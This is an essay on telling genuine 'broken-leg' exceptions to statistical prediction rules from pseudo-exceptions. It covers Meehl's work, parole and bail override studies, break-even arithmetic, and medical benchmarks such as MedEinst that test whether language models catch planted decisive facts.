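# Can language models tell genuine broken-leg exceptions from pseudo-exceptions?

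## What makes an exception genuine

A statistical rule is a formula or table, fitted to past cases with known outcomes, that gives a probability for a new case. Insurers use such rules to set premiums, and some parole boards use them to estimate how likely a prisoner is to offend again. Since the 1940s, psychologists have argued about when someone should override the rule because of something unusual in the case. Their standard example of a good reason is that a person who would very probably have gone to the movies has broken a leg.

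The question has come up again with large language models. Older rules used numbers and ticked boxes, but a language model can read a doctor's notes or an interview transcript, where broken-leg exceptions tend to appear. These texts also contain many details that seem like exceptions but barely affect the outcome, and a model that can't tell the two apart may do worse than the plain rule.

### Formula and head

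The sociologist Ernest Burgess built one of the earliest rules of this kind for the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 facts, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The rule therefore gives the next man with fewer than five points a 19 in 25 chance of reoffending, or .76, and anyone who applies it will get the same number.

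Grove and Meehl (1996) call the alternative judgment "in the head" in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A psychiatrist or an admissions committee reads the file, perhaps discusses it, and reaches a conclusion by steps that nobody writes down. Both methods can use the same facts. A formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, and a committee can consider test scores. Both can also draw on the same expertise. In his notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), Cosma Shalizi sketches a comparison in which heart specialists name the features they look for in an electrocardiogram and a statistician fits a model to those features.

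A formula, though, can't use a fact that isn't among its inputs. A judge who knows such a fact may want to override the formula, that is, to depart from its prediction in that case.

### The professor and the broken leg

The broken-leg example comes from psychologist Paul Meehl's 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist's formula gives a probability of .90 that Professor X will go to the movies tonight. If the family doctor then reports that Professor X has just broken a leg, no sensible sociologist would keep that estimate.

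The formula left out broken legs because they are too rare. Meehl's sociologist had 750 cases, and none involved a broken leg. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 professors in 10,000 are kept home by a broken leg on a given evening. A sample of 750 would then contain no such cases about 86 percent of the time. To collect even 20, which is still few for estimating a weight, the sociologist would need around 100,000 professors.

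The sociologist has no data on moviegoing among professors with broken legs, but can reasonably drop the .90 because common experience shows that injuries that keep people from moving about also keep them from activities that require it. A broken leg is one of many such injuries, and going to the movies is one of many such activities. As Grove and Meehl observe, the immobilizing effect has nothing in particular to do with movies. They also make the example more specific by giving the professor a fractured femur and a hip cast, and they use a probability of .84. The more specific injury seems an improvement, since people with a cast on the shin do get to the movies on crutches.

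Each such case is rare, but Grove and Meehl argue that there may be many different rare facts, which together cover a sizable group of people. Suppose that 200 different facts could each reverse the prediction and that each occurs in one case in 5,000. If no case contains more than one, 4 percent of all cases contain a genuine exception. Even identifying every exception perfectly could then raise the rule's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

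### Four marks, and a veteran without them

Meehl contrasted the professor with a veteran, Jones, who according to a table has a .75 chance of responding to therapy. A clinician expects Jones not to respond because he thinks Jones has a "mother problem." It is hard to find in this case any of the four marks Meehl named for a genuine exception, even though it resembles the broken-leg case in that a judge wants to override a rule because of a fact the rule does not use.

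A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check by looking at the cast or the X-ray, and careful observers will agree about it. A mother problem is a clinician's interpretation of what a patient has said or done. A second clinician with the same material might see a problem with authority, or nothing much.

A broken leg also almost always keeps people from going out, and people of every background and every school of psychology would agree that it does. Nobody has comparable experience with mother problems. Presumably some patients with them do badly in therapy and others do well, and clinicians from rival schools would disagree about which to expect.

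The broken leg and the mother problem also differ in what statisticians call interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The broken leg keeps the professor at home whatever his age or temperament, and whatever film is showing. A mother problem could easily matter with one therapist and not with another, and it might even help if it gives patient and therapist something definite to work on.

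Finally, the prediction from a broken leg requires only elementary anatomy, not a doubtful theory. To predict from Jones's relationship with his mother that his therapy will fail, the clinician has to explain how the early relationship shaped him, how it will show up in therapy, and why the treatment will not overcome it. If each of those three steps had an independent .8 chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time.

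Grove and Meehl later reduced the list to two near certainties, that the fact is true and that it has the consequence in question. They argue that ordinary predictions about human behavior usually involve neither.

The professor's case is a genuine exception because it contains a decisive fact, meaning one that the rule does not use and that is strong enough by itself to reverse the prediction. Jones's case is a pseudo-exception, since it contains a detail that feels decisive but should move the prediction little or not at all. If a judge keeps to .90 after the doctor's report, the error is a missed exception. A judge who treats Jones's mother as a reason to predict that he will not respond makes a false override, even if he then fails to respond. One in four patients like him fails to respond anyway, so a judge who makes this error will sometimes predict the outcome correctly.

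### The difference in odds

The four marks are qualitative, so it helps to relate them to a number. A convenient one is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a fact is if the outcome will occur than if it will not. Multiplying the prior odds of the outcome by this ratio gives the odds after learning the fact.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of .90 is odds of 9 to 1. A fact brings this prediction below one half only if its likelihood ratio is below 1/9, meaning the fact is more than nine times as common among people who stay home as among people who go. Jones's .75 is odds of 3 to 1, so a ratio below 1/3 is enough. In general, a fact brings a prediction of *p* below one half if its ratio is below (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1/99 for a prediction of .99.

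The first case is the broken leg, again with invented figures. Suppose 1 in 500 professors who stay home on a given evening has a newly broken leg, compared with 1 in 100,000 of those who go to the movies. The likelihood ratio for going is then 1/200. Multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 by 1/200 gives odds of .045 to 1, so the broken leg lowers the predicted probability of going from .90 to about .04.

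Suppose that clinicians note a mother problem in 40 percent of the patients who fail to respond to therapy and in 30 percent of those who respond. This is a real difference, and a clinician could base a sincere belief on it. The likelihood ratio for responding is 30/40, or .75. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 1 by .75 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, so Jones's probability of responding falls from .75 to .69. The sensible prediction is still that he will respond.

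These calculations also show that whether a fact reverses a prediction depends on how probable the predicted outcome was beforehand. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 1/5 would reverse the prediction for Jones, lowering the probability from .75 to about .38, but would lower the professor's only from .90 to .64. The prediction for Jones was therefore easier to reverse, but the mother problem is still much too weak to reverse it.

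Meehl's marks can be read as conditions for an extreme ratio that somebody can know. Objectivity matters more than one might think. Suppose that half of the patients who fail have mother problems and only a tenth of those who respond do, which gives the ratio of 1/5 again. Suppose also that clinicians detect a mother problem in 70 percent of the patients who have one and mistakenly report one in 30 percent of those who do not. They will then report one in 50 percent of the failures and 34 percent of the successes, for a ratio of .68, and Jones's probability comes to .67. The clinician's observation is therefore not decisive, although the fact itself would have been.

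Rare facts are even more vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the sociologist hears about the professor's leg through office gossip, which falsely reports a broken leg for 1 professor in 1,000 on any given evening. Real broken legs are even rarer among people who go to the movies, so nearly all the reports about moviegoers are false. The ratio for "gossip has it that he broke his leg" therefore rises from 1/200 to about 1/3, and the probability that he goes is still about .75. The sociologist should abandon the formula if the doctor reports the break by telephone, but keep to it if the only source is gossip. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, had already applied the same reasoning to psychological tests. They argued that a test is worth using only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates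 alone would.

The ratio must also hold among people who already share the facts in the rule. If the table for Jones takes account of earlier hospital stays, and problems involving the mother occur mostly in men with many earlier stays, then the .75 already includes part of the bad news about his mother, and a judge who adjusts for all of it counts that part twice. The ratio is easier to estimate when there is no interaction, because a judge can then rely on general experience. If it depends on the therapist and the patient's age, it has to come from cases like this one, and there may not be any.

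Someone reading a single file cannot see any of this, and a detail in it can look much more unusual than it is. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe how Robyn Dawes deceived his psychology colleagues at Oregon. He told the graduate admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed a screen on grades and test scores. He then slipped in applicants who had failed the screen but had some particular strength that the scores did not reflect. Nobody on the committee noticed or rated any of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, some applicant above the cutoff had a comparable strength.

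### The clinician's logic and the clinician's record

Meehl did not, however, accuse the clinician in Jones's case of a mistake in logic. The lack of any other figure for men like Jones does not by itself mean that departing from .75 ignores the evidence. If it did, making an exception for a professor with a broken leg would ignore the evidence too, since nobody has a figure for such professors either.

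A deeper problem is that Jones belongs to many classes at once. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. The actuary starts with the death rate for white men of 75. A damaged heart valve raises the figure, a daily five-mile walk and giving up smoking lower it, and an enlarged left ventricle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its own class. No table can cover all such classes, because ten yes-or-no facts already make 1,024 of them, more than the sociologist has cases. So Jones may well belong to a subclass of patients who mostly fail in therapy and whom no one has tabulated, and a clinician who suspects this is reasoning properly.

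Meehl put this in terms of two senses of probability. The table's .75 is a relative frequency, which is how often the outcome occurred in some class. The clinician's claim is about inductive probability, which is how strongly all the evidence about Jones, tabulated or not, supports a prediction. The two can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. With the broken leg they differ enormously, and everyone sides with the inductive probability. But there is no accepted procedure for calculating an inductive probability from a case history, so two clinicians with the same file may arrive at .2 and .8 without either being able to show the other a calculation.

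Meehl proposed judging clinicians' exceptions by their track record. When a clinician says that this patient is different, or that this time he feels surer, an observer can record the claim and count how often such claims turn out to be right. On a yes-or-no outcome, only one of the clinician and the rule can be right when they disagree, so his overrides improve accuracy only if he is right in more than half of the disagreements. Meehl thought this record should decide the matter, whatever the merits of the reasoning in any one case, and ended his 1954 book on the subject by writing that "always the actuary will have the final word". When psychologists looked at clinicians' results, the overrides did poorly, and Meehl came to favor reserving them for the clearest cases.

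Recht thinks that scoring predictions by their average success unfairly favors statistics, because the best possible prediction for any group of people with the same data then depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. The mathematics is right, and the argument has some force as a warning about handing decisions over to formulas, because a family doctor or a trial judge may care about things that the score leaves out. It seems less damaging to the narrower question of which facts are decisive. A broken leg is still decisive under average scoring, since hardly any of a hundred professors in hip casts would be at the movies. Grove and Meehl also argue that averages matter for a single person, since a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once would still have reason to choose a revolver with one live round over a revolver with five.

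Sometimes a clinician knows something the formula doesn't. Dawes and colleagues cite an intensive care study in which a specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severe illness. They suggest that the examination may have turned up valid predictors that the system lacked. They add that a later version, APACHE-III, did better than such judgments. Perhaps the fact behind a good override usually ends up in the formula once others have checked it, at least if it is common enough to be counted.

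Other influences are unknowable at the time of prediction. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee who happens to run into old friends in his first days out of jail, a meeting that may determine whether he offends again. Because the meeting happens after the prediction, neither a formula nor a human judge could have used it. A wrong prediction is therefore poor evidence that anyone overlooked an exception. An exception is genuine only if the decisive fact is available in some form when the judge makes the prediction.

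### Facts in the notes

Very often that form is prose. The family doctor's report is a sentence, and a study of leisure habits has no column for it.

Grove and Meehl argued that formulas can still use such facts, because anything in a document can be coded. For example, one could go through a juvenile delinquent's file and score a 1 for every adjective in the same family as "aggressive". They are right, and coding works for things that come up often. But somebody has to choose the categories before the reading starts, and no one is going to set up categories for 200 kinds of mishap that each occur once in 5,000 cases. This is the main reason the old rules didn't use free text, which the people who overrode them could at least claim to have read.

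Language models remove that advantage. Recht points out that hospitals now keep detailed electronic records of patients, that language models can process these records, and that the range of machine-readable data keeps growing. A model can detect a hip cast without having a category for it. But it will also detect everything else in the case notes, and the space a fact gets there does not reflect its likelihood ratio, so the cast may get half a line while the patient's mother gets three paragraphs.

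## How human overrides of statistical rules failed

Clinicians and parole officers have long worked from such mixed files, often with a rule's answer also in front of them. Since the 1960s, researchers have compared these people's decisions with the rule's, and the people have usually done worse. Anyone who can see the rule's answer can match its accuracy by copying it, so any shortfall comes from overrides.

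### Judges who could copy the answer

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked judges to tell whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their score profiles on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-or-false questionnaire with several scales. Goldberg's rule adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and compares the total with a cutoff. On the profiles of 861 patients, the rule was right 70 percent of the time and the judges averaged 62 percent. Even when Goldberg showed judges the rule's answer, none of them did as well as the rule.

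In 1984 Leli and Filskov ran a similar experiment on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. Their rule, fitted to an earlier set of patients, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of new patients. Without the rule, inexperienced clinicians got 63 percent right and experienced clinicians 58 percent. When they were given the rule's answer, those figures rose to 68 and 75 percent. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the rule.

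It doesn't take many overrides to produce a gap like that. If a rule is right 83 percent of the time, someone who overrides it at random will be right in only 17 percent of the cases they override. Overriding one case in eight this way is enough to lower overall accuracy to 75 percent.

Dawes and colleagues describe a baseball version of the experiment, in which participants picked the winner of the National League's Most Valuable Player award from pairs of candidates for the years 1940 to 1961. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers, and both the people who knew a lot about baseball and those who didn't averaged fewer. The knowledgeable group did worse than the other group, although some of its members may have remembered who won. They also reported using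 the rule less often, presumably because they could think of more reasons why a particular year was different.

In their 1989 review *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a rule find too many exceptions, so their wrong overrides outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians who overrode more sparingly might do better than the rule, but nobody had studied this adequately. More recent experiments with predictive algorithms have had similar results. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but they are typically wrong about when to depart from it.

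The two clinical experiments are limited as evidence about broken legs because the judges saw test scores, which wouldn't record a decisive fact such as a hip cast. The results therefore show how readily people override a rule wrongly when there are hardly any genuine exceptions to find, but not whether the same people would have recognized one.

Clinicians with richer information have not done much better, at least on average. Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies that compared human judgment with a formula, and in most of them the clinician had everything the formula used and more. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8. In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades. They had the aptitude score and high school record that a simple equation used, plus a personality inventory,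 an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, but men's grades less well.

However, these comparisons would barely detect a real talent for spotting broken legs. Grove and Meehl called a result a tie unless the two methods differed by roughly as much as 50 and 60 percent correct. If 1 percent of cases are genuine exceptions, a clinician who caught all of them and otherwise copied the formula would gain at most one percentage point, and the study would count as a tie. The 64 ties may include a few such clinicians, but the experiments in which judges could see the rule give little reason to expect many.

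### Overrides in parole and probation

Correctional agencies have recorded overrides on a far larger scale. An officer scores each person on items such as past convictions, employment and drug use. The total determines the person's risk level, which guides how closely officers supervise them. The officer may then override the result by moving the person to a different level.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Under official policy, overrides were supposed to be rare, and each one needed a supervisor's approval. Officers still overrode the assessed risk level of 27,480 people, about one in ten, and raised it in about 99 percent of those cases.

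Cohen and colleagues found that, among people whose risk levels officers changed, the original levels predicted new arrests within two years better than the adjusted levels did. The original levels had an AUC of .67 and the adjusted levels .56. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half, so guessing gives .50.

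That comparison is somewhat unfair to the officers, because nearly half of the overrides followed a policy on sex offenders and so don't show whether officers can recognize exceptions. Under that policy, officers put 93 percent of the people concerned in the top level, mostly regardless of their score. For the 13,228 discretionary overrides, the AUC fell from .67 to .63. This is a much smaller loss, but it occurred in cases where an officer had written down a reason for thinking the score wrong.

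Several Canadian studies cover similar instruments. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) analyzed records from Ontario. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) looked at which adults in Quebec received overrides but did not test whether the overrides were right. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) studied young offenders in Quebec. Cohen and colleagues also summarize a 2018 study by Guay and Parent in which, unusually, most of the overrides lowered the risk level.

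| Study | People | Overridden | Share of overrides that were upward | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, US federal | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% | Worse |
| Orton and colleagues, Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Generally worse |
| Frechette and Lussier, Quebec | 15,744 | 4.1% | 76% | Not tested |
| Guay and Parent, Canada | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse |
| Parent and colleagues, Quebec youths | 597 | 32.5% | 93% | No better |

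Accuracy did not clearly fall in every study. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues also summarize, overrides lowered accuracy so little that chance could explain the drop. Frechette and Lussier mention an Ontario study in which overrides improved prediction, but it included only 19 overrides, and a later study of 38,689 people using the same instrument had the opposite result.

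The reasons officers gave help to explain the losses. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, sorted the written justifications for discretionary overrides in an earlier federal sample. Officers most often cited a problem with drugs or alcohol, which they gave as a reason in 35 percent of these overrides. The risk score already includes substance abuse, as well as employment, criminal history and failure to comply with supervision, which were other common reasons. An officer who raises someone's risk level because of drug use is usually counting the same fact twice. Other reasons, such as the need to collect a fine, seem to concern the officer's workload and may not have been predictions.

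Frechette and Lussier found that officers in Quebec overrode the risk level of 12.6 percent of people with low scores and only 2.3 percent of everyone else. The rate was 29.8 percent for low scorers whose latest conviction was for a violent or sexual crime, and 54.1 percent if they also seemed intimidating or controlling. Every override in this last group raised the risk level. A controlling personality is more like Jones's mother problem than a broken leg, though a conviction is at least an objective fact.

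Orton and colleagues give an example of a legitimate override that is almost literally a broken leg, in which the score says high risk but the person is physically incapacitated. That override would lower the risk level, as only about 6 percent of overrides in Ontario did. It is hard to think of an equally decisive physical fact that would make a low-risk person dangerous, so fear of blame more likely explains the upward overrides. An officer who leaves a man at low risk may be blamed if he attacks someone, but nobody is likely to complain if a harmless man is supervised more than necessary.

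### When the override changes the outcome

A serious objection to all of these records is that officers act on their overrides. Suppose an officer correctly recognizes that a low-scoring man is dangerous, supervises him closely and thereby prevents a crime. The man has no new arrest, so the record counts the override as a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rate of new arrests among people whose levels were overridden is 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. This doesn't answer the objection, because both figures describe the same people and would be equal however well the supervision worked.

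Assamidanov and Powell (2023) provide better evidence in *Striking a Balance*. They studied parolees in Georgia whose scores lay near the boundary between two levels of supervision, and used the random assignment of parole officers to separate the effect of an override from differences between the parolees who did and did not receive one. Overrides to the higher level reduced new arrests, while overrides to the lower level had no significant effect. In the raw figures, 55 percent of parolees moved up had a new arrest within three years, compared with 62 percent of those whose officers followed the score.

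The objection is right in principle, but an effect of this size is too small to justify the federal overrides. Federal officers moved 17,001 people into the top level, and 16.9 percent of them were rearrested within two years. If closer supervision prevented about one arrest in nine, as the raw Georgia figures suggest, the rate without it would have been about 19 percent. Among overridden people whose scores had put them one level below the top, the rate was 27.9 percent. Most of the people officers moved to the top level did not belong there, unless federal supervision is several times as effective as Georgia's.

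The Georgia study also shows that an override can be worthwhile without being a good prediction. If extra supervision prevents crimes, giving more to people near the boundary may make sense even if officers have no special insight into who will reoffend.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

Some people do override statistical rules well. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judge can override it. The legal aim is to release most defendants while avoiding missed court dates and new arrests, which Angelova and colleagues call misconduct.

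Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by using the fact that defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random. Some judges release far more people than others, so the outcomes under lenient judges can be used to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detain would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being lenient.

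On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 percent outperformed it, in an analysis that allowed for sampling error in each judge's estimate.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar in the data available to it. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they became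 more likely to detain other defendants who were at low risk, which is a clear example of responding to a pseudo-exception.

This complicates the 1989 review's suggestion that clinicians should override more conservatively. A weak judge who made half as many overrides would do less damage but would not become a good one. Experience also doesn't seem to teach the skill, since the two groups had served for similar lengths of time.

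Human overrides succeeded in a different way at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The county discovered after introducing the tool that a technical fault had caused some inputs to register as zero, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it.

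The workers had a considerable advantage because they had heard the call and could look up many of the records that the faulty tool had failed to count. They succeeded largely by noticing that a score did not fit those records. Success was also measured against the score the tool should have displayed, so the result doesn't show that people can improve on a tool that is working properly. Still, a rule can't detect for itself that an input is missing, and never overriding the tool would have left all of these errors in place.

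Dawes and colleagues cite a 1990 study of business forecasting in which Blattberg and Hoch recommended a compromise, giving equal weight to a model's forecast and a manager's. The managers had inside information that the models lacked. Averaging the forecasts uses some of that information and limits the damage when a manager is wrong. However, it would give a professor in a hip cast a nearly 50% probability of going to the movies.

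### The arithmetic of rare exceptions

Even a judge with a good eye for exceptions can easily lose accuracy by overriding, because there are so many more ordinary cases in which to make a mistake. How many mistakes a judge can afford depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the prevalence, or the share of all cases that are genuine exceptions.
- *h* is the share of genuine exceptions that the judge catches.
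- *f* is the false-override rate, or the share of ordinary cases in which the judge overrides the rule.
- *a* is the rule's accuracy on ordinary cases.
- *b* is the rule's accuracy on genuine exceptions.

When a prediction is yes or no, overriding the rule reverses its answer. If the rule is right with probability *b* in genuine exceptions, the reversed answer is right with probability 1 − *b*, so overriding raises the chance of being right by 1 − 2*b*. If the rule is right with probability *a* in ordinary cases, overriding lowers that chance by 2*a* − 1. The total effect on accuracy is the gain times the share of all cases that are genuine exceptions the judge overrides, minus the loss times the share that are ordinary cases the judge overrides.

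change in accuracy = *p* · *h* · (1 − 2*b*) − (1 − *p*) · *f* · (2*a* − 1)

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 1 percent are genuine exceptions. The rule is right in 75 percent of the ordinary cases and always wrong in the exceptions. An apparently excellent judge catches 90 percent of the exceptions and wrongly overrides the rule in 5 percent of the ordinary cases.

The judge corrects the rule in 90 of the 100 exceptions but also overrides it in 495 of the 9,900 ordinary cases. The rule would have been right in about 371 of those 495 cases and wrong in about 124, so these false overrides lose a net total of about 248 correct predictions. Even with the 90 corrections, the judge makes about 158 fewer correct predictions than the rule, and accuracy falls from 74.3 to 72.7 percent.

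About 214 of the 585 overrides were right, including 124 that were right by luck. That is only 37 percent, well short of the half needed for overrides to improve on the rule's accuracy. A judge might never notice this, because there are still plenty of successes to remember.

Setting the change in accuracy to zero gives the break-even false-override rate.

break-even *f* = *p* · *h* · (1 − 2*b*) / [(1 − *p*) · (2*a* − 1)]

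In the example the rate is 1.8 percent. Even if the judge caught every exception, it would be only about 2 percent, or 1 ordinary case in 50. The table gives the rate for other values, assuming that the judge catches every exception and the rule is wrong in all of them.

| Prevalence of genuine exceptions | Rule 60% accurate on ordinary cases | Rule 75% accurate | Rule 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
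| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 26% | 11% | 6.6% |

The break-even rate is roughly proportional to prevalence, so a judge who helps when 5 percent of cases are exceptions can do harm when 1 percent are. The rate also falls as the rule improves, because departing from a better rule does more harm.

A judge's decision to override is evidence that the case is a genuine exception. In the example, the judge overrides in 90 percent of genuine exceptions and 5 percent of ordinary cases, so an override is 18 times as likely in a genuine exception. Few clinical signs are that informative, but an override would have to be about 50 times as likely for overriding to break even.

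The formula assumes that, in ordinary cases, false overrides are equally likely whether the rule is right or wrong. But a colorful detail may be slightly informative, as the mother problem was when it lowered Jones's chance of responding to therapy from .75 to .69. If all 495 false overrides were based on equally informative details, they would reduce the number of correct predictions by about 190 instead of 248, which is still more than twice the judge's gain from the real exceptions.

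These figures don't apply directly to the correctional records, because nobody knows how common genuine exceptions are among offenders, and risk levels are not yes-or-no predictions. If 1 percent of cases are genuine exceptions and the rule is 75 percent accurate, a judge who catches every exception but is only as accurate overall as the rule alone overrides about 3 percent of all cases. The officers in the studies overrode between 4 and 33 percent. The comparison makes the losses unsurprising, but it doesn't prove what caused them.

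The calculations so far treat all errors as equally bad, which is often unreasonable. Suppose a rule recommends a drug, and the patient's notes mention a severe allergy to it. Missing the allergy could kill the patient, whereas a needless override means using the second-best drug. If an error on a genuine exception is *k* times as bad as an error on an ordinary case, the break-even rate of false overrides is *k* times as high. At *k* = 10, a judge who catches every exception can wrongly override the rule in about 20 percent of ordinary cases and still break even. The judge in the worked example breaks even at *k* = 2.75. If errors on ordinary cases are instead four times as bad, perhaps because a false override sends a harmless person to jail, the break-even rate falls from 2 percent to half a percent.

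Upward overrides in parole and probation are harder to defend on the grounds that one kind of error is worse than the other. An agency may well think that failing to supervise a future offender is ten times as bad as supervising someone harmless. That ratio applies to everyone in its caseload, exception or not, so the agency can account for it by closely supervising everyone whose predicted probability of reoffending is above 1 in 11. Officers who instead pick out low-scoring people who strike them as controlling are also being more cautious, but they lose some of the rule's accuracy.

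## Experiments that plant a decisive fact

Parole records can't show how many genuine exceptions the officers missed, because nobody knows which files contained one. Researchers who test language models can avoid this problem by writing the files themselves. They take a case whose familiar details point to one answer, plant a fact that should reverse it, and count how often the model gives the familiar answer anyway.

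Most of these experiments are medical. They use a term from psychology, the *Einstellung* effect, which means that a habitual way of solving problems keeps people from seeing when a problem needs a different approach. None of them gives the model a statistical rule. The model has only what it learned in training about which symptoms go with which diseases. The experiments therefore test for something like a missed exception, but without an explicit probability for the model to override.

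### One changed line in a patient's history

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient narratives covering 49 diseases. Each is a minimal pair, meaning that the control case and the "trap" case differ only in the fact under test. That difference changes the correct diagnosis.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen, and someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the control version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The correct diagnosis is then a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has traveled to the lungs. Chen and colleagues' baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

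The cases come from DDXPlus, a large collection of synthetic patients that gives probabilities for each patient's possible diagnoses. Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were within half a percentage point of each other. A language model then turned each record into a narrative and picked the phrase that best distinguished the two diseases. It replaced that phrase with a comparable finding from the rival disease's list, under instructions to change nothing else.

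A pair stayed in only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged that its trap narrative made the new diagnosis plausible and likely. Four physicians with more than eight years' experience then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each, including whether both cases were clinically plausible and whether the edit was minimal. The physicians mostly agreed with one another, and 96.1 percent of the pairs passed.

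These checks test whether the cases are realistic better than they test whether the planted fact is decisive. The model judges were given the intended diagnosis and only had to rate it likely. The physicians reviewed diagnoses instead of making them, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

### What became of the cases GPT-5 solved

The main measure is the trap rate, which is the share of pairs in which a model repeats its control-case diagnosis for the trap case, where that diagnosis is wrong. It includes only pairs whose control case the model diagnoses correctly, because a model that fails the control may lack knowledge of the disease.

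GPT-5 solved 54.3 percent of the controls, or about 2,923. It got both cases right in 15.8 percent of all pairs, or about 849. Its trap rate was 51.9 percent, which means that it repeated the old diagnosis in about 1,516 of the pairs whose control it solved. In the remaining 558 or so of those pairs, it must have named a third disease.

The same subtraction works for the other models. The last three columns of the table divide up the pairs whose control the model solved.

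| Model | Controls solved | Trap also right | Old diagnosis kept | Third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Naming a third diagnosis is still an error, but a different one from giving the familiar answer. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table, yet it got a smaller share of these traps right than GPT-5 did. When it avoided the familiar diagnosis, it usually named another wrong disease.

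### Unmentioned, underused or explained away

Chen and colleagues also examined the written reasoning behind three models' errors. In about 35 percent of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning omitted the planted fact. In 43 percent, it included the fact but gave it too little weight, and settled on the likeliest-looking disease without checking whether the fact counted against that diagnosis. In the other 22 percent, it explained the fact away, for example by inventing a mechanism that made the fact fit the old diagnosis. GPT-5 itself classified the errors, and human experts who checked a subset largely agreed with it.

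If these figures are right, GPT-5 had noticed the decisive fact in nearly two-thirds of the cases it got wrong. Language models' advantage over a formula with fixed inputs is that they can find a hip cast in a long file, but finding it seems to be easier than using it correctly. The figures assume that the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, but a model can restate a fact without using it, and its answer may be affected by facts it doesn't mention.

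Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, found a similar gap between knowing a fact and using it. In one of their examples, a woman with severe kidney disease takes a full dose of the diabetes drug metformin. Six models averaged 92 percent on direct questions, such as whether that dose is dangerous for such a patient. They averaged 25 percent on tasks that required them to apply what they knew, such as judging whether the patient's record supports or contradicts a statement that the treatment will bring its usual benefits.

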